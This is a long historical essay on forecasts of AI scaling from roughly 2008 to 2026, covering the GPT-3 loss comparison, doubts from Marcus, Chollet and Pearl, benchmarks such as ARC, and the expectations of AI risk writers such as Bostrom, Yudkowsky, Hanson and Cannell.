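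Branwen attributed the strong form of the scaling hypothesis to OpenAI and the weak form, in which researchers must still invent each part of the mind, to DeepMind. Under the strong form, researchers must still find a design they can enlarge, such as the transformer, but new abilities should then appear without anyone planning them. GPT-3's arithmetic favors the strong form, because nobody had built a part for doing sums.

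Branwen knew of no one who had predicted GPT-3's abilities numerically. The closest estimate in the essay's footnotes is from 2017, when Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues asked people to judge sentences written by language models and concluded that the models needed "10 to 20 more years of research" to match people. This forecast about text prediction gave a timeframe, but in years of research rather than computing power. By December 2020, Branwen was complaining that almost no researcher would say what a trillion-parameter model would be able to do.

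Branwen's forecasts about other people were worse than those about the technology. In the essay, Branwen thought it unlikely that many organizations would change course because of GPT-3. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen, 2022) reported that DeepMind and Google Brain were both prioritizing scaling and that Facebook was releasing its own model. It also predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and Branwen has since called the forecast "the most important wrong prediction" in the piece.

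### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

*The Scaling Hypothesis* contains a unit error that affects its argument. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, while the 1.73 comes from the formula in the GPT-3 paper, which uses natural logarithms.

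| Unit | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Bits | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |
| As compared in the essay | 3.32 (bits) | 1.73 (nats) | 48% |

The scaling law for model size that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 gives the loss in nats, so it can serve as a check. For a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, it gives

(8.8 × 10^13 / 1.5 × 10^9)^0.076 ≈ 2.30

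which is also the natural logarithm of 10. GPT-3 therefore lowered the loss by about a quarter. (Even this comparison is approximate, because OpenAI tested the two models on different text.)

Branwen then asked what another 30 percent reduction would bring, given how much a 50 percent reduction had brought. With the units corrected, the loss fell by 0.57 nats from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and by the same formula a thousand times more compute would lower it by another 0.49, which is only slightly less. The mistake made progress up to GPT-3 look faster than it was and the case for continuing look weaker.

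### The case for disappointment

The most careful doubts came from nostalgebraist, who used these models constantly. The day after the GPT-3 paper appeared, nostalgebraist published "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", which argued that GPT-2 had already shown what much larger transformers could do and that GPT-3 was mostly more of the same. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) explained that the disappointment was with the paper, which tested the model badly, not with the model.

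The 2021 piece, an unfinished draft, also gives an unusually clear account of the enthusiasts' argument:

1. Spending more on compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. This could continue until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. The loss falls fast enough, at sizes people can afford, to make models noticeably smarter.

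nostalgebraist accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. Enthusiasts supported it mainly by saying that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought nobody had properly shown this. A prompt tests whether a model can guess what the user wants as well as whether it can do the task, and larger models get better at both. On most tasks GPT-3 did only about as well as a fine-tuned BERT, which was 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or all that extra size had added very little.

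There was good evidence that prompts matter this much. In a reply to the draft, another pseudonymous writer, janus, described asking GPT-3 to sort lists of five numbers. It got 28 percent right with a plain English description of the task, and 50 percent with ten worked examples. When janus wrote the prompt to look like documentation for the programming language Python, with no examples, it got 76 percent right.

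nostalgebraist also drew on experience with a chatbot that had written more than 80,000 posts. Moving it to a larger model, which happened three times, made a difference that was almost too small to notice. The text made sense for longer before it went wrong, but when it did go wrong it was just as absurd. From this nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it.

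janus gave the best reason to doubt this prediction. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. The chance of success is then

(chance of getting one step right)^100

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of finishing a 100-step task. At 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Both writers could therefore be describing the same change, which would look like slightly longer stretches of good text to someone reading samples and like a useless model becoming useful to someone who needs the whole task done.

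Nostalgebraist's prediction about reasoning failed, as Patel's example of the Mathematical Olympiad shows, although the models in that example had further training as well as greater size, and nostalgebraist was writing only about size. The prediction that larger models would take over routine language tasks was right. A third prediction, that GPT-4 would still sometimes kill off a character and later write as if the character were alive, is hard to score because a single such error would confirm it.

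nostalgebraist had already withdrawn part of the argument when publishing the draft in November 2021. It said that abilities grow gradually with size and almost never switch on suddenly, with arithmetic as the only known exception. An added note acknowledges early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tests, which showed two more tasks where performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

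## Why did most machine learning researchers expect limits?

nostalgebraist came to doubt larger language models by using them every day. Most machine learning researchers had more general doubts, many of them older than GPT-2. They thought neural networks lacked something that size could not supply, or that the money would run out first.

### How common was the doubt?

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the field's two main conferences, and 352 replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date for a 50% chance moved to the 2130s. In *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, a talk given shortly after GPT-3 came out, Bergal concluded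 that answers so sensitive to wording deserve little weight.

Bergal, who worked at AI Impacts, also compared two surveys that asked how much of the distance to human-level AI the field had already covered. Robin Hanson asked people with at least 20 years in their subfields, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent in those 20 years. At 5 percent every 20 years, the full distance would take 400 years to cover. Answers to a similar question in the 2016 survey implied about 36 years for all respondents, and about 140 for those with 20 years' experience. Bergal attributed the difference to AI having made little progress for a long time and then a lot, so the forecast depends on which period one extrapolates.

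The writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Eighteen of them named a year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the average was 2099. Only Kurzweil, who said 2029, and Brooks, who said 2200, let Ford publish their answers under their names.

Most researchers expected AGI eventually, but well after the 2020s. These surveys give little evidence about whether they thought bigger versions of existing networks would get there. The NLP Community Metasurvey asked language researchers something close to that in 2022. Only 17 percent agreed that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field, though respondents had guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would agree. Belief in scale was evidently much less common than researchers thought, even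 two years after GPT-3, and it was probably rarer still in 2019. But the statement was strong, and a researcher could reject it while expecting large gains. In the same survey, 57 percent thought recent research had moved the field significantly toward AGI.

### Outside the training data

In 1997 the psychologist Gary Marcus trained small networks to output the same number they were given. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one unit for each digit, and used only even numbers for training. The networks copied those correctly, and some new even numbers too, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), they output 14 (1110). Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had been off in every training example, and the networks never learned to turn it on.

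In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus argued that much larger networks could still only interpolate between examples they had seen, not extrapolate beyond them. He had good evidence. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36 percent. A program that was good at the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Marcus thought deep learning might be "approaching a wall" and would have to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI.

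François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a popular programming library for neural networks, argued in Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning*, dated May 2017, that deep learning was limited by its need for examples. He described a network as a chain of smooth transformations that turn inputs into outputs. To learn the right transformations, it needs many examples close to every case it will meet. A network learning to land a rocket on the moon would need thousands or millions of launches, he wrote, while people need only a few because they can work out the physics.

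From this, Chollet predicted that programming, science and long-term planning would stay out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them". Even with millions of product descriptions paired with the finished code, he argued, nobody could train a network to read a description and write the program. He thought more layers and more data would help only superficially. In *The future of deep learning*, on the Keras Blog, he extended the argument to self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as in text prediction.

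The prediction about programming was wrong, since language models now write working software from descriptions like the ones he had in mind. Language models also soon handled some of Marcus's examples. He had defined a "schmister" as a sister between 10 and 21 years old, and wrote that people can use such a word at once, while deep learning had no way to learn from a definition. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used them correctly in sentences. Chatbots also easily answer questions like Marcus's about whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He had written that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to tackle such questions with deep learning.

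Marcus had conceded that with infinite data and computing power, "there might be little need for any other technique". The text on the web is finite, but it covers so much that most requests are close to something in it. Similarly, his network would probably have copied 15 correctly if he had also trained it on odd numbers. So someone could accept that networks only interpolate and still expect scaling to work, as long as most of what people want from AI is close to existing text. GPT-3 solved three-digit sums that were almost all missing from its training data, which suggests that it had learned some rules too.

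### A test that data could not buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (November 2019), Chollet made a more careful version of this argument. He argued that developers with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at almost anything, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to gain skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, GPT-3 could do many things without being very intelligent.

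Chollet built a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Three people with high IQs, working separately, solved every puzzle between them. Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach the test, though he called his claims about what a solution would mean "highly speculative".

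Results on ARC, François Chollet's puzzle benchmark, supported his view for about five years. GPT-3 scored zero, and in 2024 GPT-4o, trained with far more compute, scored only about 5 percent. That December, OpenAI's o3, which was further trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76 percent. The large gain came from these later additions to the scaling path, after larger pretraining runs had hardly helped.

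A harder version puts the solver into unfamiliar games without instructions. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described it as the only general test of its kind that AI had not saturated. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the test also preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and counting actions comes close to measuring the efficiency Chollet had in mind.

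Chollet was partly right about the method. In 2019 he suggested solving ARC by searching for short programs that turn each input grid into its output grid. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose agents write and test such programs, and which scored 87 percent on the second version of ARC. Astra also wrote out the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in its own shorthand. But language models wrote both the programs and the rules, and Chollet had thought that kind of network could not learn to program.

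Two of the doubts survive in a weaker form. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases, which a high score does not guarantee. Marcus had also warned that networks do well on much of a field but that nobody can fully trust their answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

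### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, made the most rigorous argument for expecting limits. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorted questions into three levels: association (what one observation reveals about another), intervention (what would happen if somebody acted), and counterfactuals (what would have happened if somebody had acted differently). Data from one level cannot, on their own, answer questions from a higher one.

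For example, in a hypothetical hospital, half of the patients are severe cases, and doctors give a drug to 80 percent of those but only 20 percent of the mild cases.

| Patients who recover | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| Severe cases | 50% | 30% |
| All patients, as recorded | 58% | 70% |
| All patients, if everyone got the same treatment | 70% | 55% |

The drug helps both groups, yet the patients who took it recovered less often, because most of them were severe cases to begin with. Pearl writes the two kinds of probability differently:

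P(recovery given drug) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

P(recovery given do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The second calculation is right only if the illness was already severe before the doctors chose a treatment. If the drug had made mild cases severe, the first would be the better guide. The hospital's records could look the same either way, so choosing between the calculations requires knowing whether the drug affected severity, and adding more patients would not settle that.

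Pearl concluded that systems that only fit data cannot reason about actions or explanations, and so cannot be the basis of human-level AI. The mathematics still holds, but a language model's data, unlike hospital records, include reports of clinical trials, instructions, and arguments about who was to blame. A model that learns to predict "in the trial, the drug raised recovery from 55 to 70 percent" has learned the result of an intervention by association alone. Pearl accepted this in an interview with Amstat News (2023), saying that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

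Specialists in causality were surprised too. In Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, one of them recalls expecting ChatGPT to fail at causal questions because it had learned only from observations. Instead, ChatGPT correctly answered that smoking causes lung cancer and that lung cancer does not cause smoking.

Such answers could be repetition. *Causal Parrots* argues that models may succeed only where their training text already states the causal facts. Testers can check for this by changing a question's words while keeping its structure. In *Caliper* (2026), this lowered average accuracy on questions about interventions from 61.8 to 54.2 percent, hardly better than guessing yes or no. The drop came mostly from small open models, so it is weak evidence about the best ones. *METER* (2026) found that models trained to reason were about as good as ordinary ones at finding causes in a passage, but did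 better on interventions and counterfactuals. People scored above 90 percent on all three tasks.

### Children, labels and slow thinking

Three of the best-known researchers in deep learning had doubts about its methods. Geoffrey Hinton had helped to popularize backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter. In September 2017 he told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of it, partly because people clearly do not need so many labelled examples. He thought the next advance might come from a graduate student who distrusted everything he had said.

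Developers kept backpropagation but dropped most of the labels. After GPT-3, Hinton joked that the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters", or 2 to the power of 42. By 2023 he thought backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had seen the problem with labels. From 2016 he compared machine learning to a cake, with learning without labels as the cake itself, learning from labels as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. This describes today's training well. But he hoped that machines would learn how the world works mainly from video, by predicting what comes next. Text was easier to predict because a model can give a probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens, but it cannot list every possible next video frame, and averaging them produces a blur. LeCun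 took the success with text as a sign that self-supervised learning worked, but he still expected understanding to come from elsewhere. In October 2020 he compared enlarging language models to trying to reach the moon by building higher-flying aeroplanes.

In 2018, Marcus thought prediction without labels was useful, but he did not expect it to solve the problems on his list. He was right about the amount of data needed. By common estimates, a child has encountered about 100 million words by the age of 13, while GPT-3 trained on more than 2,000 times as many. This inefficiency matters less for text, which is plentiful, than for robotics or the rare cases Welling had in mind.

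Yoshua Bengio discussed scale in a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019. He used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He said deep learning was good at the fast kind, but he did not think larger datasets and models would be enough to produce the slow kind. He wanted networks that focus on a few concepts at a time and reason about them in steps.

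Bengio was right that deliberate reasoning would need something extra, as o3's result on ARC shows. He expected it to require new kinds of network, but developers made a lot of progress by training ordinary language models to write out their reasoning, much as Brockman had suggested that spring.

### The cost

Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, agreed that larger networks worked better, but he expected cost to limit their growth. In December 2019 he told *Wired* that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold each year. He said an experiment might now cost seven figures, but costs would not reach nine or ten figures because nobody could afford that. OpenAI passed that limit less than three years later, in 2022, when it trained GPT-4, which Altman has since said cost more than $100 million.

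Like Carey, he extrapolated a rate of growth that was already ending, and he also underestimated what companies would pay. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-3's cost at little more than a ten-thousandth of the Manhattan Project's. Bergal calculated that higher spending alone could keep compute on its old trend only until 2022. She expected compute growth to slow but wasn't sure that progress would slow much with it, and she was right to treat the two separately.

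Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT made a more technical case in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which appeared in July 2020, after GPT-3, and so counts as a reaction. They argued that, in theory, making a network k times better takes at least k^4 times the compute. In practice, image recognition needed closer to k^9, so halving the error took about 500 times the compute. They concluded that progress along existing lines was becoming unsustainable.

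Developers never needed to halve the loss in language, which by OpenAI's formula would have taken far more compute still. GPT-3 could do many things GPT-2 could not, though its loss was only about a quarter lower. Thompson and colleagues measured progress on fixed tests, which don't capture new abilities. They were right that developers would need more efficient methods, which, according to Kaplan, have since produced most of the gains.

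Bergal treated cost separately from the claim that current methods were insufficient. AI Impacts had collected published arguments for that claim in 2019, and she listed several kinds: networks might lack built-in knowledge of the world, causal models, a grasp of hierarchical structure such as clauses within clauses, or enough data. She thought, in what she called a non-expert judgement, that nobody had enough evidence to say the methods were fundamentally insufficient.

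She also identified a disagreement that often went unstated. Some people expected AI to automate one job at a time, and thought this would take a very long time because AI had not yet managed even the most basic jobs. Others thought a general system might come first and then take on many jobs at once. Self-driving cars, which were years late, fit the first view. GPT-3 did many tasks that nobody had trained it for, which was early evidence for the second.

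### Why Google and DeepMind did not go first

Google Brain and DeepMind both had more computing power than OpenAI, but Branwen argues that neither believed in scaling. In Branwen's account, Google Brain was too practical, and built very large models mainly when it could expect to use them in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind held only the weak form of the scaling hypothesis and took the brain as its guide. Google funded it, so it had no need to take big risks. OpenAI could not have won by using DeepMind's method, so it had little to lose if scaling failed.

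Branwen, an outsider, inferred this mostly from what the laboratories published, but DeepMind's record fits it well. Legg had proposed the brain as a guide in 2009. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review by Demis Hassabis and three colleagues, argued that studying the brain would speed up the search for new algorithms. Hassabis told Patel in February 2024, in a recollection that does not flatter him, that he had not expected language models to become as grounded in reality as they had without experiencing the world directly.

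DeepMind's researchers did notice abilities that nobody had planned. A group that included Matthew Botvinick found that networks with memory, trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, learned how to learn new ones. It happened with every design they tried. "You can't stop it," Botvinick said. GPT-3's few-shot learning is a similar effect, but the group found theirs in reinforcement learning, where the laboratory was already putting its effort.

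The explanation fits Google Brain less well, mainly because of Noam Shazeer. He co-wrote the transformer paper and the 2016 study that found that size matters in language models. In 2017 he and colleagues built networks with up to 137 billion parameters, which saved computation by using only a small part of the network for each word. In November 2018, three months before GPT-2, his team reported transformers with up to 5 billion parameters, more than three times GPT-2's size. T5, which he also worked on, followed in October 2019 with 11 billion parameters and about a tenth of GPT-3's training compute.

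Some researchers at Google therefore believed in making models larger, and for a time Google trained larger language models than OpenAI did. The two laboratories differed more in how they tested their models. Shazeer's team judged the 2018 models on translation and on the benchmark of shuffled sentences, and the T5 researchers fine-tuned their model for particular tasks. Neither project was designed to test what a model could do from a prompt alone, which was the most surprising thing about GPT-2 and GPT-3.

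David Luan, a vice president at OpenAI before he moved to Google, gave a more mundane reason on the podcast *Latent Space* in 2024. He said that researchers at Google Brain each received credits to spend on chips, so anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade about twenty colleagues to give up their own work. OpenAI could use most of its computers for one project. Luan was speaking four years after GPT-3, and his account makes his former employer look good. But if he is right, a Google researcher could have been fully convinced of the case for scaling and still been unable to train GPT-3.

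## What route did AI risk writers expect, and who among them differed?

Most people who wrote about the risks of AGI expected it to come by a route other than scaling language models, and they explained why at length. Risk writers were well placed to see the scaling path coming, because they took AGI more seriously than most machine learning researchers did and did not need colleagues to give up their chips.

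### Bostrom's five routes

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the best-known book on the subject, considered five ways to get a mind far more capable than a human one, but did not settle on one: AI, copying a brain into a computer, improving people biologically, connecting brains to machines, and building better networks and organizations. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that improving people first was perhaps the most attractive path, though he was stating a preference rather than predicting what would happen.

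Bostrom saw no special reason to favor neural networks. He described how they and genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, had revived AI research in the 1990s, but he did not want "to elevate them above the many other techniques in machine learning". He saw AI research as a search for shortcuts to an ideal reasoner that, like AIXI, no computer could run, and neural networks were one kind of shortcut. In 1998, when he made his case from computing power, he had expected the software to come from bottom-up methods like the brain's, which was closer to what happened.

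Bostrom came surprisingly close on language. He reported a common view that understanding language as well as an adult is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. Anyone who managed it would either have general AI already or be a very short step away. A reader in 2014 could have concluded either that researchers should work on language or that language was too hard to start with. Bostrom did not propose text as training material.

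The systems of the time gave him little reason to expect more from neural networks. Go programs played like very strong amateurs, and he thought they might beat the world champion in about a decade at their rate of improvement. Less than two years after the book came out, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which relied on neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

Bostrom also thought progress might be very uneven. Attempts to build AGI might fail almost completely "until the last missing critical component is put in place", and the finished system might then improve itself very quickly. Someone who expected this would have learned little from a smooth curve of falling loss.

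### Could computers repeat evolution?

Moravec had argued in 1976 that because evolution produced intelligence, engineers could soon do so too. Bostrom objected that evolution also produced immune systems and bodies that repair themselves, and engineers are still far from matching those. He then estimated how much computing power it would take to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in a single year. With a very simple model of a neuron, his figures give

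10^25 neurons × 1,000 operations a second × 10^9 years of evolution in one year = 10^37 operations a second

Other assumptions gave him a range from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 reached 3.4 × 10^16, and computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. Engineers could search far more efficiently than evolution, whose search is mostly wasted, but Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. The table shows how long the wait would be.

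| Saving from a better search | Low estimate (10^31) | Simple neurons (10^37) | High estimate (10^44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 years | 137 years | 184 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 30 years | 70 years | 117 years |
| 20 orders of magnitude | No wait | 3 years | 50 years |

Given such a wide range, Bostrom reasonably concluded that the argument from evolution is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. He added that even the high estimate might be too low. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^30, anyone who asks about it will live on a planet where it did, so their existence does not show that intelligence evolves easily.

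The scaling path did not require this search. Evolution had to find a design for the brain, whereas OpenAI's researchers started from a network that people had designed and trained it on text that people had written. One brain's lifetime of computation is a better comparison for GPT-3's training. At Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in thirty years, a third of what GPT-3's training took. A year of simulated evolution at 10^37 operations a second would take about 10^21 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

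### Yudkowsky on understanding

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a 2008 book chapter, he called it "an extremely questionable assumption" that large computers would be the key to making AI possible. He thought futurists talked about hardware because it is easier to measure than progress in understanding intelligence.

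Yudkowsky still thought hardware mattered, because the better the computer, the less its programmers need to understand to build an AI. Natural selection was the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error and no understanding at all. So he did describe something like the scaling path, but as a way to get AI that nobody could control. He argued that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI by brute force and does nothing obvious to make that AI safe.

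He objected to neural networks on the same grounds. They are opaque, so users cannot tell how they reach their decisions, and their developers had not been thinking about safety. As an example, he told a story about a network that the US Army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather. Branwen later investigated and found no good evidence that this happened, though researchers have documented many real cases of the same problem.

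Later in 2008, Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would arrive. Turchin, in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, summarizes Yudkowsky's position as being that AI depends on one crucial idea rather than on hardware, which makes its timing unpredictable. This is his clearest difference from the hardware forecasters, because the price of computing can't be used to predict when someone will have an idea.

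Yudkowsky considered both whether anyone could build a safe AI without understanding it and whether anyone would build a powerful one without understanding it. His doubts about safety don't rule out someone building a powerful AI this way, and his remarks on hardware suggest that it could happen. But he expected insight to matter most for building powerful AI too, and that expectation fits the history much less well, since the transformer, though an important idea, did not explain how intelligence works.

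### MIRI's two agendas

MIRI's December 2014 research agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", assumed little about how AI systems would be built. In it, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein listed mathematical problems, such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to theorems it has not yet proved, and how an AI could justifiably trust a successor smarter than itself.

Soares defended this approach in July 2015. "Creating a powerful AI system without understanding why it works is dangerous," he wrote, and he complained that many researchers were already making neural networks more capable without knowing why they worked so well. He argued that researchers do not yet understand a problem if they cannot say how to solve it even with unlimited computing power. His example was chess, where Shannon described in 1950 how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly,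 long before any real computer could play well. Nobody could say how to make a beneficial AI even with unlimited computing power, so MIRI worked on that first.

This is only weak evidence of what MIRI expected. A small institute might reasonably study problems that matter on every route, or prepare for the route where its work is most likely to help. But an institute confident of the scaling path in 2014 would probably have spent some time on neural networks.

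MIRI added a research agenda on machine learning systems in 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described eight research areas on how to keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems become more intelligent and independent. It focused on the difficulty of specifying the right goal and of avoiding unwanted behavior when the specified goal is slightly wrong. MIRI planned for about half of its research team to work on the new agenda while the rest continued with the old one.

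MIRI's work on the agenda was a brief hedge more than a change of mind. Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the four people who wrote it, left in 2017, and MIRI did little more work on it. Late that year, according to Turchin, MIRI raised its probability of AGI within two decades, though it gave no numbers. It had changed its view of how fast AI was progressing more than its view of which method would lead to AGI.

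### Hanson's objection

Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky for reasons that had more to do with the nature of intelligence than with safety. He doubted that intelligence was a single thing that one insight could unlock. He thought a capable mind mostly knows many separate things, and he expected AI to improve through many small advances across many organizations.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years writing down everyday facts as logical statements. Yudkowsky thought such statements meant nothing to the program that stored them. Hanson also doubted that ordinary AI research would reach human level soon. He thought brain emulations, detailed software copies of particular people's brains, would probably come first, perhaps within a century.

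Hanson wrote that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architectures as minor additions. GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mainly through more computing power and text, so Hanson's account describes it better than anything Yudkowsky wrote at the time. But Hanson had pictured people building up the content piece by piece, and he did not predict that one general method would extract it from web pages.

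Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to their argument in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky pointed out that the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, which he took as evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied that a large gain in one board game was weak evidence of how sudden progress would be in general. Neither applied the result to language models, for which accumulated human knowledge turned out to be essential.

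In the 2015 forum thread *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, people collected the best arguments against worrying about AI. One commenter recommended Hanson's essay "Irreducible Detail" for its doubts about general intelligence. Someone replied that the brain does have many specialized parts, but that a very general learning system builds them.

### Cannell's universal learner

Jacob Cannell developed that idea into the longest early argument by a risk writer for large learned networks. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) contrasts two theories of the brain. In the first, evolution built the brain as a collection of special-purpose programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. In the second, evolution supplied a general learning system with some simple drives, and the brain learns the rest from experience. Cannell thought that Yudkowsky, Hanson and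 to some extent Bostrom had relied too much on the first theory.

His best evidence came from brains that had received the wrong inputs. In 2000, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from their eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed the edge detectors typical of visual areas, and the animals could see with it, though less well than normal. Some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, using brain regions that normally process vision.

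If a brain is mostly a general learner, engineers do not have to work out how each ability functions. Cannell argued that deep learning already worked this way, with simple learning algorithms on fast graphics chips, and that this was a path to AGI and "perhaps the only viable path". He also compared sizes. A single GPU could train a network with about 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections, while the brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Both comparisons give the same ratio:

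10^11 / 10^7 = 10^14 / 10^10 = 10,000 GPUs

He concluded that a large organization could soon reach that scale and that AGI "could be surprisingly close". He quoted Hanson's sentence about mental content and computing resources and said recent evidence supported it.

A reader replied that brains have much the same specialized regions in every person, that damage to one of them can permanently remove a single ability, and that many animals can walk soon after birth. Deep learning, by contrast, needed a million labelled pictures or a million pairs of translated sentences to learn what people learn from far less. The reader added that whenever an AI technique becomes fashionable, someone claims that the brain works that way. Another critic pointed out that researchers still tuned each network heavily for its task.

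These are good objections to Cannell's theory of the brain, but his forecast could be right even if most of them hold. Networks did need far more examples than people, but developers had far more text to give them. The forecast was weakest on what the networks would learn from. Cannell wrote that "the data is what matters", but he gave text no special role. His plan was for an AI to grow up in a virtual world, unaware that it was in a simulation, while its developers tested its values.

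### Shakirov's chatbots

Vladimir Shakirov, a much less well-known writer in Moscow, did give text that role. His *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) argued that human-level AI was reasonably possible within five to ten years. He drew on Yudkowsky and Bostrom for his account of the danger but took his evidence from recent deep learning papers.

Shakirov based his argument about language on perplexity. If a network writes something grammatically, logically or semantically inconsistent, it must have given too much probability to an inappropriate word, so its perplexity is higher than it needs to be. A chatbot with low enough perplexity would therefore write coherent stories, answer with common sense and reason logically. Mahoney had reached a similar conclusion from compression, but Shakirov connected it to measurements of how networks improve with size.

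Shakirov used two studies from February 2016, one by Jozefowicz and colleagues. In the other, perplexity fell from 38 to 27 when the researchers enlarged the network's main layer from 256 to 1,024 units. Shakirov predicted a perplexity below 20 for 4,096 units and below 15 for 8,192. At the same rate of improvement, it would fall to about 19 and 16, so his second figure was a little optimistic. He thought that a combination of such networks, trained on 10 billion words, might bring perplexity under 10, and that no one could say in advance how much common sense the result would show.

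By his reading of Shannon, the lower limit for people was about 12:

2^(0.648 bits per character × 5.5 characters per word) ≈ 11.8

He was therefore predicting that networks would guess the next word better than people do. GPT-3 reached roughly that level four years later. Its loss of 1.73 per token, at about four tokens for every three words, corresponds to a perplexity of about 10 per word, though this was measured on different text.

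This probably makes him the risk writer who came closest to the full forecast. But he wrongly expected capable chatbots "even in this year", and he also supported his dates with much weaker arguments. One was that networks already matched 70 percent of the human cortex, so the other 30 percent should take about three years. He also proposed many other routes, including video games, new memory designs and ready-made modules for vision, speech and robotics. A reader in 2016 would have had trouble telling which of these predictions to trust.

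### Christiano's conditional claim

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more cautious argument in "Prosaic AI alignment" (November 2016). He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that "doesn't involve qualitatively new ideas about 'how intelligence works'". He wrote that there was "a reasonable chance (>10%) that we will build prosaic AGI", and that if it was possible, there was a significant chance of roughly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years.

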